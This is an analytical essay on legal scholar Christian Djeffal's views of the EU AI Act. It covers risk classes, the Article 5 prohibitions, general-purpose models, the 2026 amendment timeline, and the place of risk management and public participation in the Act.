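# Christian Djeffal on the EU AI Act

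## The AI Act and Djeffal's view of what law does to technology

Christian Djeffal is professor of Law, Science and Technology at the Technical University of Munich. He studies how law shapes technology, especially the technology public authorities use. In June 2023, while the European Union was still negotiating its Artificial Intelligence Act, he gave an interview for Meinungsbarometer.info's *Wie gut kann die EU KI regulieren?* (2023), a German collection of expert positions on the draft. He approved of the basic design, which sorts AI by the risk of its uses, and considered the alternatives worse. He also wanted changes, including abstract criteria for what counts as a high-risk use and a role for users and citizens in managing the risks.

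### The Act in outline

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, counted 113 articles, 180 recitals and 13 annexes on 144 pages. As a regulation, the Act binds people and companies directly, without national legislation. The European Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), the Commission adapted the proposal's system of conformity assessment from EU product safety law, along with much of the vocabulary. The Act treats AI systems roughly as older EU law treats lifts or toys. The maker checks the product against a set of requirements before putting it on the market, and authorities monitor it afterwards.

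The European Parliament and the Council signed the final text on 13 June 2024, and it was published in the Official Journal on 12 July, according to the legal database EUR-Lex. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Most duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not anyone pays for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) loosely calls them makers and users, and notes that one organisation can be both. A ministry that builds and uses its own risk-scoring software has both sets of duties.

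Article 5 prohibits certain practices. Bruegel's *The European Union AI Act* gives social scoring and facial recognition databases as examples. Most of the Act concerns high-risk systems, which Article 6 defines in two ways. First, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that law requires an outside body to check the product. Second, a system is high-risk if it is intended for one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among these uses. A provider can still keep a system in a listed area out of the high-risk class if it judges that the system poses no significant risk of harm, but it must document that judgment and register the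 system.

Providers of high-risk systems must run a risk management process (Article 9), train and test on data that meet quality criteria (Article 10), keep technical documentation (Article 11), ensure adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) and maintain a quality management system (Article 17). Before marketing a system, they must put it through a conformity assessment, in which the provider or an outside body, depending on the case, checks that it meets these requirements. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers to assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights before first using them.

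The transparency duties in Article 50 also apply to many systems outside the high-risk class. Providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial, and people must be able to know when they are dealing with a machine. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the legal definition, which covers models that are markedly general, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. Providers of models that carry systemic risk have further duties.

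### What applies in December 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed the dates of several of them. It has been in force since 27 July 2026. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, common specifications, official guidance and the national authorities that are supposed to supervise the rules. The standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law, and otherwise has to work out alone what, say, sufficient robustness means for a hiring tool.

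The dates below follow the amending regulation and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| General provisions and the original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025; models already on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) | 2 August 2026; the marking duty for generators already on the market, 2 December 2026 |
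| New prohibitions on non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Components of the EU's own large-scale IT systems (Annex X) | 31 December 2030 |

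In December 2026, an employer can therefore use software covered by Annex III to screen applicants before any of the Act's high-risk duties bind the employer or the vendor. The fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 is also postponed, but data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply.

For many products, the wait will be longer than the table suggests. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. Under the recitals, once one unit of a type and model is lawfully on the market, the provider may keep selling more units without new duties as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

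The amendment also lightened some duties. Article 4 used to require all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They must now take measures to support it, but need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A narrower definition of "safety component" excludes AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or performance, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moves almost entirely from the Act to its own regulation, to which the Commission must add matching AI requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. For other products under Annex I, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law already protects people equally well, so that manufacturers need not meet the same requirement twice. Simplified documentation, previously limited to small and medium-sized firms, extends to companies that have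 just outgrown that category. Deployers that must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment may reuse parts of their existing data protection impact assessment.

Other changes added prohibitions on AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, and on systems that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks them by marketing a system meant for that purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to make such material. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, gained exclusive authority over most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and over AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. More providers and deployers may now process sensitive personal data,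 under strict conditions, to find and correct bias.

According to the recitals, none of this lowers the level of protection. That claim is defensible for the requirements, most of which survive, but harder to defend for the timetable, because people assessed by Annex III systems will wait sixteen months longer for the safeguards the legislature promised them in 2024.

### What Djeffal has written on it

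Two texts by Djeffal deal directly with the Act, and both predate the final version. One is the interview of 19 June 2023. The other, *The EU AI Act at a crossroads* (Djeffal, 2023), is a European Law Blog post on the trouble generative AI caused for the draft while the Commission, Council and Parliament held different positions on it. A search of preprints and German legal commentaries for 2024 to 2026 found no statement by him on the adopted Act or the Omnibus. The search did not cover parliamentary hearings, interviews or the press, so he may have commented there.

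His other work bears on the Act less directly. He wrote on automated decisions in German administrative law in 2017, published a report on AI in public administration in 2018, and contributed to the volume *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* in 2020. He explains his view of how law and technology relate most fully in a chapter on AI in German public administration in Kohtamäki and Peuker's *Die Digitalisierung der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2023), a German-Polish comparison. He left the draft Act out of that chapter because the negotiations were close to an end and the outcome would affect both countries alike. The chapter presents a view of law in general, with examples from outside the Act.

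### Limit, ground and design

Djeffal describes AI as a bundle of general-purpose technologies that can serve very different ends. He argues that their opportunities and risks are not fixed but depend on how people design each system. If he is right, a legislature that can only permit or forbid these technologies can regulate them only crudely, because engineers and their clients decide much of what makes a system harmful or useful while they are building it.

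Djeffal distinguishes three functions of law. In its limiting function, law restricts technology and sets conditions for developing and using it. Under German administrative procedure law, for example, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion.

In its motivating function, law promotes or even demands innovation and the use of technology. Djeffal describes law's two roles as "Grenze und Grund", limit and ground. As an example of a ground, he cites Article 4 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which commits states to carry out or promote research into new technologies suited to disabled people, and to promote their availability and use. He also derives an indirect duty to use AI from the right to good administration in Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, insofar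 as AI helps authorities reach impartial and fair decisions within a reasonable time. He adds that German tax offices could guarantee such a procedure only once they had automated risk management.

This last inference is open to challenge. By its wording, Article 41 binds the EU's own institutions, so it does not cover a German tax office, which serves only as an illustration. The article also requires a result without specifying how to achieve it, and more staff or a simpler tax code might work as well. Djeffal's phrase "in so far as" leaves room for that objection, but it also makes the duty depend on showing, case by case, that AI does the job better than the alternatives.

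Djeffal adds a third function, design, in which law brings the legislature's aims into the process of building a system by shaping either the procedure or the goals of the work. He therefore distinguishes procedural from substantive design duties. A procedural duty structures how people design a system, for instance by requiring a technology assessment or risk management. A substantive duty gives the designers a goal that ranks alongside functionality and effectiveness. The established example is data protection by design, in Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and another is IT security. Djeffal finds the usual German label for such duties, "durch Technikgestaltung" (through the design of technology), misleading because the duties also concern the organisation around a machine, such as who may use it and how. He thought substantive duties might do well in public administration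 because authorities develop many of their own systems. In 2023, procedural duties were only beginning to grow in German and European administrative law.

In practice, the two kinds of duty depend on each other. A team that manages risk needs some idea of which risks are acceptable, which is a substantive question. A team told to build in data protection needs a procedure for checking whether it has succeeded. The distinction is mainly useful for identifying what a given article leaves open. A team can fully comply with a procedural duty and still produce a bad system, and a substantive duty may set a good goal without specifying how to reach it.

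### The Act sorted by function

Djeffal does not sort the AI Act under these headings in the chapter. The classification below applies his terms to the final text and should not count as his view.

Article 5 mostly limits technology, but for the provider of an ordinary image generator, its newest prohibition works much like a substantive design duty backed by a heavy sanction. The provider complies by building in adequate safeguards against generating intimate images of real people, such as filters or training the model to refuse.

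The requirements for high-risk systems mostly concern design. Risk management and quality management are procedural requirements, while data quality, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity are substantive because they are goals. The final conformity assessment is a limit, because a system that fails it may not go on the market. The fundamental rights impact assessment is also procedural, but it applies to deployers, who often receive finished software and can change how they use it more easily than they can change the product. Djeffal's broad notion of design covers such changes in use because it includes the organisation around the system.

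General-purpose models come mainly under procedural design duties, namely documentation and, for the riskiest models, risk assessment. Under the transparency rules, engineers have to build generators that mark synthetic content, while telling people that a text or video is artificial is a condition on its use.

The Act gives the least space to the motivating function. Article 1 lists support for innovation among the Act's purposes, and each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. A sandbox is a controlled setting where a provider develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision. Smaller firms get priority in the AI Office's own sandbox and lighter paperwork generally. These measures make it easier to build AI lawfully, but no article requires an authority or a company to use AI.

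The limits in Article 5 already apply, but the largest block of design duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028. In his interview with Meinungsbarometer.info, Djeffal said the draft's strength was its focus on process, which enables people to take responsibility for what they develop. That process is not yet compulsory for high-risk systems, the Act's main concern.

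## Risk classes, prohibitions and generative AI

In his interview with Meinungsbarometer.info, Djeffal argued for sorting AI by risk. He said that a legislature cannot treat all uses of AI alike and cannot base its rules on other features, such as the specific technology, so the rules should depend on the use. He criticised the draft for merely listing high-risk uses, such as hiring and the assessment of pupils, and said the legislature still needed to add abstract criteria.

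The first premise is hard to dispute. Software that sorts holiday photographs may use much the same techniques as software that sorts job applicants, but only the second can keep someone from getting a job. Djeffal did not argue for the second premise in the interview, though there is a practical case for it. A rule that covered only neural networks would miss a simple points formula that rejects the same applicants just as unfairly. The conclusion does not strictly follow, because a law can also base duties on a model's capabilities or how many people it reaches, as the EU later did for the most powerful models.

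### Two hiring tools

Djeffal's example of hiring shows that a list alone can leave it unclear which systems are high-risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI for recruitment, notably for screening or filtering applications, and treated every system under that entry as high-risk. A tool that ranks applicants clearly fell under it. A tool that only puts their CVs into a uniform layout might have done so too, since it has no purpose outside recruitment, and its maker would then have had the same duties as the maker of the ranking tool.

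The final Act keeps the list but exempts some systems on it. Under Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also be intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgment, or prepare an assessment. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

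The ranking tool fails this test. The Commission's draft guidelines count tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates as high-risk, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) notes that this can hold even if a human makes the final decision. Such a tool will usually profile applicants as well, because EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate matters such as a person's work performance or reliability.

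The layout tool probably qualifies for an exemption, since the law firm Freshfields gives converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. But Cuatrecasas notes that the exemptions do not apply when a tool is part of a larger system whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A vendor that builds the layout tool into a ranking package would therefore have to show that the tool is a separable component and contributes nothing to the ranking.

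### How far the criteria go

Article 6(3) can only take uses out of the high-risk class, whereas Article 7 allows the Commission to add, modify or remove uses in Annex III. A new use must fall within one of the annex's eight areas and carry a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the criteria for judging this, including how widely people use a system, whether it has already caused harm, how far people depend on its output, whether anyone can correct or reverse that output, and whether other EU law already addresses the risk. Another criterion is the system's autonomy, although Djeffal, in his work on public administration, objects to measuring risk by the degree of automation.

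Djeffal did not say whether his criteria should narrow the list or extend it. If he wanted to exempt harmless tools, Article 6(3) largely does so. If he wanted the law to cover harmful uses that nobody had listed, Article 7 only partly achieves this, because its criteria guide the Commission and impose no duty on providers until it acts. Only the legislature can add a use outside the eight areas to the annex, by amending the Act.

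Some of this was already in the draft when he spoke. Article 7 of the 2021 proposal had most of the same criteria, but it only allowed the Commission to add uses. By June 2023 the Council and the Parliament had each proposed a test for exempting listed systems. His description of a mere enumeration therefore fits the Commission's version of Article 6 better than the draft as a whole.

In a joint statement published by Amnesty International (2023), Access Now, the European consumer organisation BEUC and other signatories opposed the exemptions and urged lawmakers to restore the Commission's original wording of Article 6. They argued that the changes would put responsible developers at a disadvantage. The worry is reasonable, because under Article 6(3) the provider judges its own system, and a careless provider may judge it generously. The main protection is the provider's duty to document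 that judgment, because national authorities can request the document. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration entry.

A list also gives firms legal certainty, which abstract criteria tend to reduce. Armand Zorn, a Social Democratic member of the German parliament who took part in the same debate as Djeffal, praised the draft for clear rules that help small firms without large legal departments. Djeffal also counted clear duties among the benefits of regulation for start-ups, but the additional criteria he demanded would tend to make those duties less clear.

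The first years of Article 6(3) show the drawback. According to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy, 2026), the Commission had to explain the test in guidelines by 2 February 2026 and consulted on a draft until 23 June. It published that draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), on 19 May, 21 months after the Act entered into force. A list with narrow exemptions is still a sensible compromise, since most providers can start from the list entry and need the criteria only if they want to claim an exemption.

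### Ebers's objection

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, argues that the Act is not truly risk-based. The technology industry association CCIA Europe supported his paper. In his view, a risk-based law would use evidence to weigh each system's actual risk against its benefits, whereas Annex III classifies typical cases in advance. Software that finds duplicates in a dataset or improves the language of a text can fall under the annex, and its provider must then prove that it qualifies for an exemption.

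Ebers's criticism of the evidence is the most persuasive part of his argument. The Commission conceded in its impact assessment that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce, and neither the recitals nor any accompanying document explains how the criteria now in Article 7(2) led to the original list. Ebers concludes that the categories are a political compromise and largely arbitrary. Djeffal's demand for abstract criteria addresses a similar problem, since it is harder for a legislature to list uses without giving reasons if it must state its criteria.

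Ebers goes too far when he writes that the Act does not consider benefits, because Article 7(2) requires the Commission to take into account how large and how likely a system's benefits are. His criticism is fairer for systems already on the list, whose providers cannot avoid the classification by showing that their product does more good than harm. Assessing risk case by case, as he prefers, also has a drawback that he underrates, because a firm would need to assess its system's risk before it knew whether the law required a risk assessment. He would keep the Act and thinks that guidelines, delegated acts and standards can repair it.

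### When a ban is justified

Djeffal agreed with the draft that AI needs red lines because it can already do so much. But he called a ban the "ultima ratio", or last resort, and wanted the legislature to ban a system only if no legitimate use of it could be expected. In his view, social scoring had to be judged against that standard case by case, and the law had to define the relevant situations. Zorn considered social scoring incompatible with the EU's basic values and wanted it banned.

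The final wording is closer to Djeffal's position. In the EU AI Act's *Article 5*, an online edition of the amended text, the ban covers AI that evaluates or classifies people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the score leads to worse treatment that meets one of two conditions: it occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or out of proportion to their behaviour. A city that refused a family a nursery place because of unpaid parking fines would probably meet the first condition. A lender that judges an applicant by past repayments uses the data in their original context, and the Act treats credit assessment as high-risk but does not forbid it.

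This wording also shows a weakness in Djeffal's test. Unjustified treatment cannot be legitimate, so a ban on it passes the test by definition, and authorities and courts are left with the hard decision about what is unjustified. A ban on all "social scoring" would fail if anyone found a single legitimate use. The result therefore depends mostly on how narrowly the legislature describes the practice. The prohibition on predicting crime works the same way. It covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits, and exempts tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts.

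Djeffal's condition that a technology be banned only if no legitimate use remains is also stricter than it needs to be. A technology could have a few useful applications and still do so much damage that people would be better off without it. Djeffal wanted legislators to weigh a ban carefully, which would allow a ban in such a case, but his condition would rule it out.

### Has technology overtaken Article 5?

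Djeffal predicted in the same answer that technical development would overtake Article 5 sooner than any other article. The obvious evidence is the two prohibitions the EU added in 2026, on intimate images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material. The first, point (ba), covers realistic video and audio as well as images, extends to depictions of sexually explicit activity, and requires "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". The second, point (bb), does not apply where national law provides a defence, as it may for criminal investigations or for testing whether a system complies.

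Under the new paragraph 1a, a provider whose system is not intended for such material is responsible for missing safeguards only if the system can produce it "without requiring significant technical modification". Paragraph 1b exempts edits, such as a changed background, that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the nature of the sexual activity. According to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

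Djeffal is not known to have commented on these prohibitions, but they fit his test fairly well. An app built to undress people without their consent has no legitimate use, while an ordinary image generator has many and can stay on the market if its provider adds safeguards. The recitals also protect medical images and clothing try-on apps.

The evidence for his forecast is mixed. In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such generators. That is close to what he predicted. But an app called DeepNude was already producing fake nude images from photographs of women in 2019, two years before the Commission's proposal. The tools had since spread and improved, so the amendment closed an old gap as much as it responded to new technology.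 The legislature also left all the original prohibitions in place.

The forecast looks weaker in its comparison of Article 5 with every other article. Generative AI had upset the Act's classification by use before the legislature adopted the Act, and the negotiators had to write a new chapter as a result.

The amendment also shows that the EU can update the list of bans. The Commission published the wider reform package on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), about eight months before the amending regulation took effect. That is quick for EU legislation. The ban had strong support in Parliament, whose co-rapporteur Michael McNamara called the ban a key part of Parliament's mandate in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, and it could be included in a package that had an August deadline. A less popular prohibition might take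 much longer, because changing Article 5 requires the full legislative procedure, while the Commission can amend Annex III by delegated act.

### Models without one intended purpose

Djeffal opens his 2023 European Law Blog post by describing how large language models surprised people by producing content that is often indistinguishable from human work. He writes that ChatGPT's popularity makes the question of how to govern AI more pressing. He then describes two open letters, one calling for a six-month moratorium on experiments and the other warning of extinction, and observes that these debates had brought generative AI into the middle of the deliberations on the Act. He notes that the positions of the three EU institutions overlapped on many other issues.

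The difficulty comes from how the Act classifies systems. According to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the decisive factor is the intended purpose that the provider specifies. Bruegel compares this structure to older EU product law, where a product has a single, well-defined purpose. A language model has no such purpose. An employer can paste twenty CVs into a chatbot and ask for a ranking, even if its provider never offered it for hiring. The chatbot would always be high-risk if regulators classified it by everything people could do with it, but might never be if they went only by the provider's general description. For this reason, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, doubted that the draft could sort generative systems into risk classes. They added that nobody could predict these systems' future risks.

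Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) traces the several answers the institutions tried. Under the French presidency, the Council proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that could be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency wanted such AI to meet all the high-risk duties. In June 2023, the Parliament proposed duties for "foundation models", the large models on which others build applications, regardless of risk class. France, Germany and Italy later opposed binding rules for the models themselves. They preferred to regulate uses and have developers follow a code of conduct, with sanctions only after repeated breaches, according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*. Their position was close to Djeffal's premise that rules should depend on how AI is used.

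Kutterer (2024) recounts in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that the compromise of December 2023 regulated general-purpose models anyway and introduced a new category, systemic risk. The final Act has two tiers of rules for them. Under Article 53, providers must document their models, give companies that build on them the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. There are some exceptions for open-source models.

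Models with systemic risk form the upper tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. The provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, as the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) explains. Article 55 requires providers in this tier to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. They can use a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

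Ebers sees this chapter as a break with the risk-based approach. He argues that a provider cannot foresee the concrete risks of a model that people use for thousands of purposes, and that the Act defines systemic risk too vaguely to guide anyone. He adds that smaller models can be as risky as larger ones, and that France and Germany lobbied to keep their companies Mistral and Aleph Alpha below the threshold.

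The Commission's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this criticism. A provider can also test for some dangers without knowing how a model will be used, such as whether it gives competent help with a cyberattack. But training compute remains a crude measure of danger, and the vagueness of "systemic risk" leaves much for the code of practice to specify.

The chapter only partly fits Djeffal's criteria. It bases duties on the type of model and the amount of computing used to train it, contrary to his premise about technology. But the duties are mostly procedural and do not prescribe a particular technical solution, an approach he praised in the draft. By his criteria, a threshold that triggers a procedure is easier to defend than a rule about how to build the model.

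The chapter also leaves the case of the employer with the chatbot to the rules on high-risk systems. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a general system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. From December 2027, an employer that turns a chatbot into a ranking tool may therefore have to meet requirements written for software companies. The 2026 amendment requires the original provider to help by handing over documentation, disclosing known failures and giving access for tests. The provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

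## Risk management, participation and outside checks

For high-risk systems, the Act mostly prescribes the process a provider must follow. In his interview with Meinungsbarometer.info, Djeffal urged the legislature to build on this strength of the draft by giving the processes substance. He said the final text should on no account try to regulate the technology itself through specific technical rules.

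Djeffal had already explained his preference for process rules in November 2022, when he wrote about the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation explainer *Is the DSA Revolutionizing Algorithmic Risk Governance?*, he argued that rules about process can cover risks nobody knows about yet. For example, a maximum error rate for hiring software would address one danger its drafters had thought of, while a duty to keep looking for dangers would also cover later ones, such as any effects on the rankings once applicants start writing their CVs with chatbots.

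The drawback is weaker enforcement. An inspector can easily compare an error rate with a limit, but will struggle to prove that a provider with complete paperwork assessed its risks poorly. Djeffal acknowledged in the explainer that the success of such procedures depends largely on their design.

### The reflexive approach

Under a reflexive approach, people who build or use AI examine its effects on society and adjust it as they go, rather than following a fixed technical procedure. In *Reflexive Prompt Engineering*, Djeffal (2025) applies this approach to prompts, the instructions people give to generative AI. His framework has five components: prompt design, system selection, system configuration, performance evaluation and prompt management.

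A school that wanted a chatbot to comment on pupils' essays could apply all five. It would write the prompt so the comments dealt with the argument and ignored dialect, choose a suitable model, and set how much the answers could vary. Teachers would then compare the comments given to different groups of pupils, and save the tested prompts for colleagues to reuse and revise.

*Reflexive Prompt Engineering* presents prompt engineering as a link between developing AI and deploying it, because an organisation can use it to change a system's output without altering the underlying model. Djeffal connects this to "Responsibility by Design", which means building in ethical considerations from the start. The Technical University of Munich's profile of him describes a related idea, "Law by Design", which means building in principles such as fairness and transparency in the same way.

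The paper's abstract does not mention the AI Act, but the framework suits deployers, who usually cannot retrain the models they use. However, a careful prompt may hide a bias the model learned in training without removing it, and the deployer may never see the training data. Prompting carefully is also voluntary, so it depends on people who are willing to do it, whereas a law must also cover those who are not.

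Gunther Teubner's theory of "reflexive law", from the 1980s, is about how law can steer companies and other institutions indirectly, by shaping how they organise themselves and make decisions. Djeffal's framework is about prompting, and its abstract does not mention Teubner, so the shared word "reflexive" is not evidence that he draws on the theory.

### A hiring tool goes through the process

The table sets out four parts of the Act's process for high-risk systems.

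| Part | Who acts | Who checks | Are affected people heard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Provider | Whoever carries out the conformity assessment; authorities afterwards | No duty to consult them |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Commission, before it publishes the reference | Interest groups can take part |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Provider or an outside body | Authorities, mostly afterwards | No |
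| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Market surveillance authority receives the results | No duty to consult them |

Under Article 9, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must manage risk for as long as the system is in use. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Schuett, 2022) cites the international standard ISO 31000, which defines risk management generally as coordinated activities to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk. The Act more specifically requires the vendor to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add what it learns after launch, and take suitable measures.

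One such risk is that the software marks applicants down for career gaps, which would hurt mothers more often than other applicants. The vendor could remove that factor, test whether the difference in scores disappears, and warn employers about the remaining risk. It must then judge whether that risk is acceptable. Engineers can measure how much lower mothers score, but they cannot determine from those measurements how large a difference an employer may tolerate.

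Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, examined this step in the draft, which required providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that a narrow reading of the phrase was unworkable, and preferred the Parliament's amendments, which allowed for reasonableness and for weighing costs and benefits. Because deciding which risks are acceptable involves values, they wanted regulators to give detailed guidance or take part in the decisions, and affected people to have meaningful input. The final Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and still leaves providers to judge which risks are acceptable.

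A harmonised standard could make the vendor's task easier. Djeffal is not known to have written about the Act's standards, but they affect his argument because they can reintroduce technical detail that the legislature kept out of the law. That detail is less binding in a standard, since a provider may ignore the standard and show compliance in another way.

Article 40 calls on everyone involved in writing the standards to seek balanced representation and the effective participation of all relevant stakeholders. To take part, a trade union or disability group needs staff who can follow technical committees for years. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* treats stakeholder representation as a separate issue, alongside the standards' complexity, accessibility and timing.

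For the conformity assessment, the vendor checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the software meets the Act's requirements and applies the CE mark. No outside organisation has to check the software first. The same is true of everything in Annex III except biometric systems. Providers of those systems need a check by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated, unless they have fully applied harmonised standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the outside check that product law already requires.

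Only some employers must then assess the software's effects on fundamental rights. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, point out that Article 27 does not cover private employers that provide no public services. A public hospital that bought the ranking software would have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain would not, even if it had ten times as many applicants. The hospital would have to describe how it will use the software, for how long and how often, which groups the software is likely to affect and how it could harm them. It would also have to explain how staff will oversee the software and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

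Lasek-Markey and Hogan also note that the Act sets no explicit penalty for ignoring Article 27. National legislatures can provide one, because Article 99 requires them to set penalties for infringements of the Act.

### Djeffal's case for participation

Djeffal's main criticism of the draft was that it lacked participation, especially in risk management. He told Meinungsbarometer.info that working with users and citizens was very important for recognising and handling risks, and that rules on it were absolutely necessary. He thought that companies, their compliance departments and bodies such as the TÜV, Germany's technical inspection organisations, could not fully grasp on their own what a new system would mean for society.

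Djeffal offers little argument for this in the interview, but he offers more in a letter he had sent to the Commission 18 days earlier. The letter, *Comments on the Draft of Commission Delegated Regulation* (Djeffal, 2023), concerns audits under the DSA. He argues there that nobody can identify a platform's risks accurately by examining only its technology or its data. His example is the effect of image filters on the mental health of young people, particularly girls. He says that anyone who wants to address it has to talk to the girls. He adds that the needs of children and people with disabilities often become clear only when these groups have a chance to take part.

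This argument is stronger for most of the uses listed in Annex III than for many of the products under Annex I. Djeffal writes that participatory risk assessment is valuable beyond online platforms, but he also contrasts the changing risks of social media with the more static ones of industrial product safety. The AI Act covers both kinds of risk. Passengers can probably add little to an engineer's tests of a sensor in a lift. A blind job applicant, however, may know that ranking software misreads the CV format her screen reader produces, a problem the vendor might never think to test for.

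He named the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the DSA as laws that already had similar rules. Article 35 of the GDPR requires an organisation carrying out a data protection impact assessment to seek the views of the people whose data it will process, or of their representatives. This duty is binding, but it applies only "where appropriate" and must not compromise commercial interests or security.

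The DSA's rule is more detailed but has less legal force. Under Recital 90, platforms should involve representatives of users and affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations when they assess risks and design measures against them. The recital suggests surveys, focus groups and round tables. A recital explains the purpose of a law and can guide its interpretation, but it does not create duties by itself. Djeffal nevertheless called this involvement an obligation, and proposed writing the views of the most affected groups into the rules for auditors.

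Djeffal proposed that auditors test those views mainly where they had reasonable doubts about a platform's compliance, because making participation a standard part of every audit might be disproportionate. His project at the Technical University of Munich, *REMODE*, set out to develop a method and toolbox for involving the public in assessing and designing social media platforms.

### What the final Act added

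A binding duty was under negotiation when Djeffal gave the interview. The Parliament's position of 14 June 2023 would have required deployers assessing effects on fundamental rights to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, and to give them six weeks to reply. Smaller firms would have been exempt. The negotiators dropped this duty and kept a weaker version in the recitals.

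In *Participatory AI and the EU AI Act*, Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues compared the Act's recitals with its articles. They searched the recitals for words such as "stakeholder" and "consult", and reviewed the remaining ones by hand. Twelve recitals describe some form of participation between a provider or deployer and the people who use a system or are subject to it. Most only concern informing people, but five mention consulting or involving them.

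Two of the five matter most for Djeffal's criticism. Recital 65 says that a provider choosing measures against risk should, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders. Recital 96 says that deployers could involve stakeholders in the fundamental rights impact assessment. Ullstein and colleagues found no such requirement in the corresponding Articles 9 and 27. They found an explicit call for stakeholder participation only in Article 95, on voluntary codes of conduct. They left out institutional processes such as writing standards, so Article 40 does not contradict their result.

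The final Act follows the DSA, which also puts participation in a recital, and falls short of the GDPR. Djeffal had cited both laws as models, so the recitals partly meet his demand. But Article 9 does not require a vendor to speak to any applicants.

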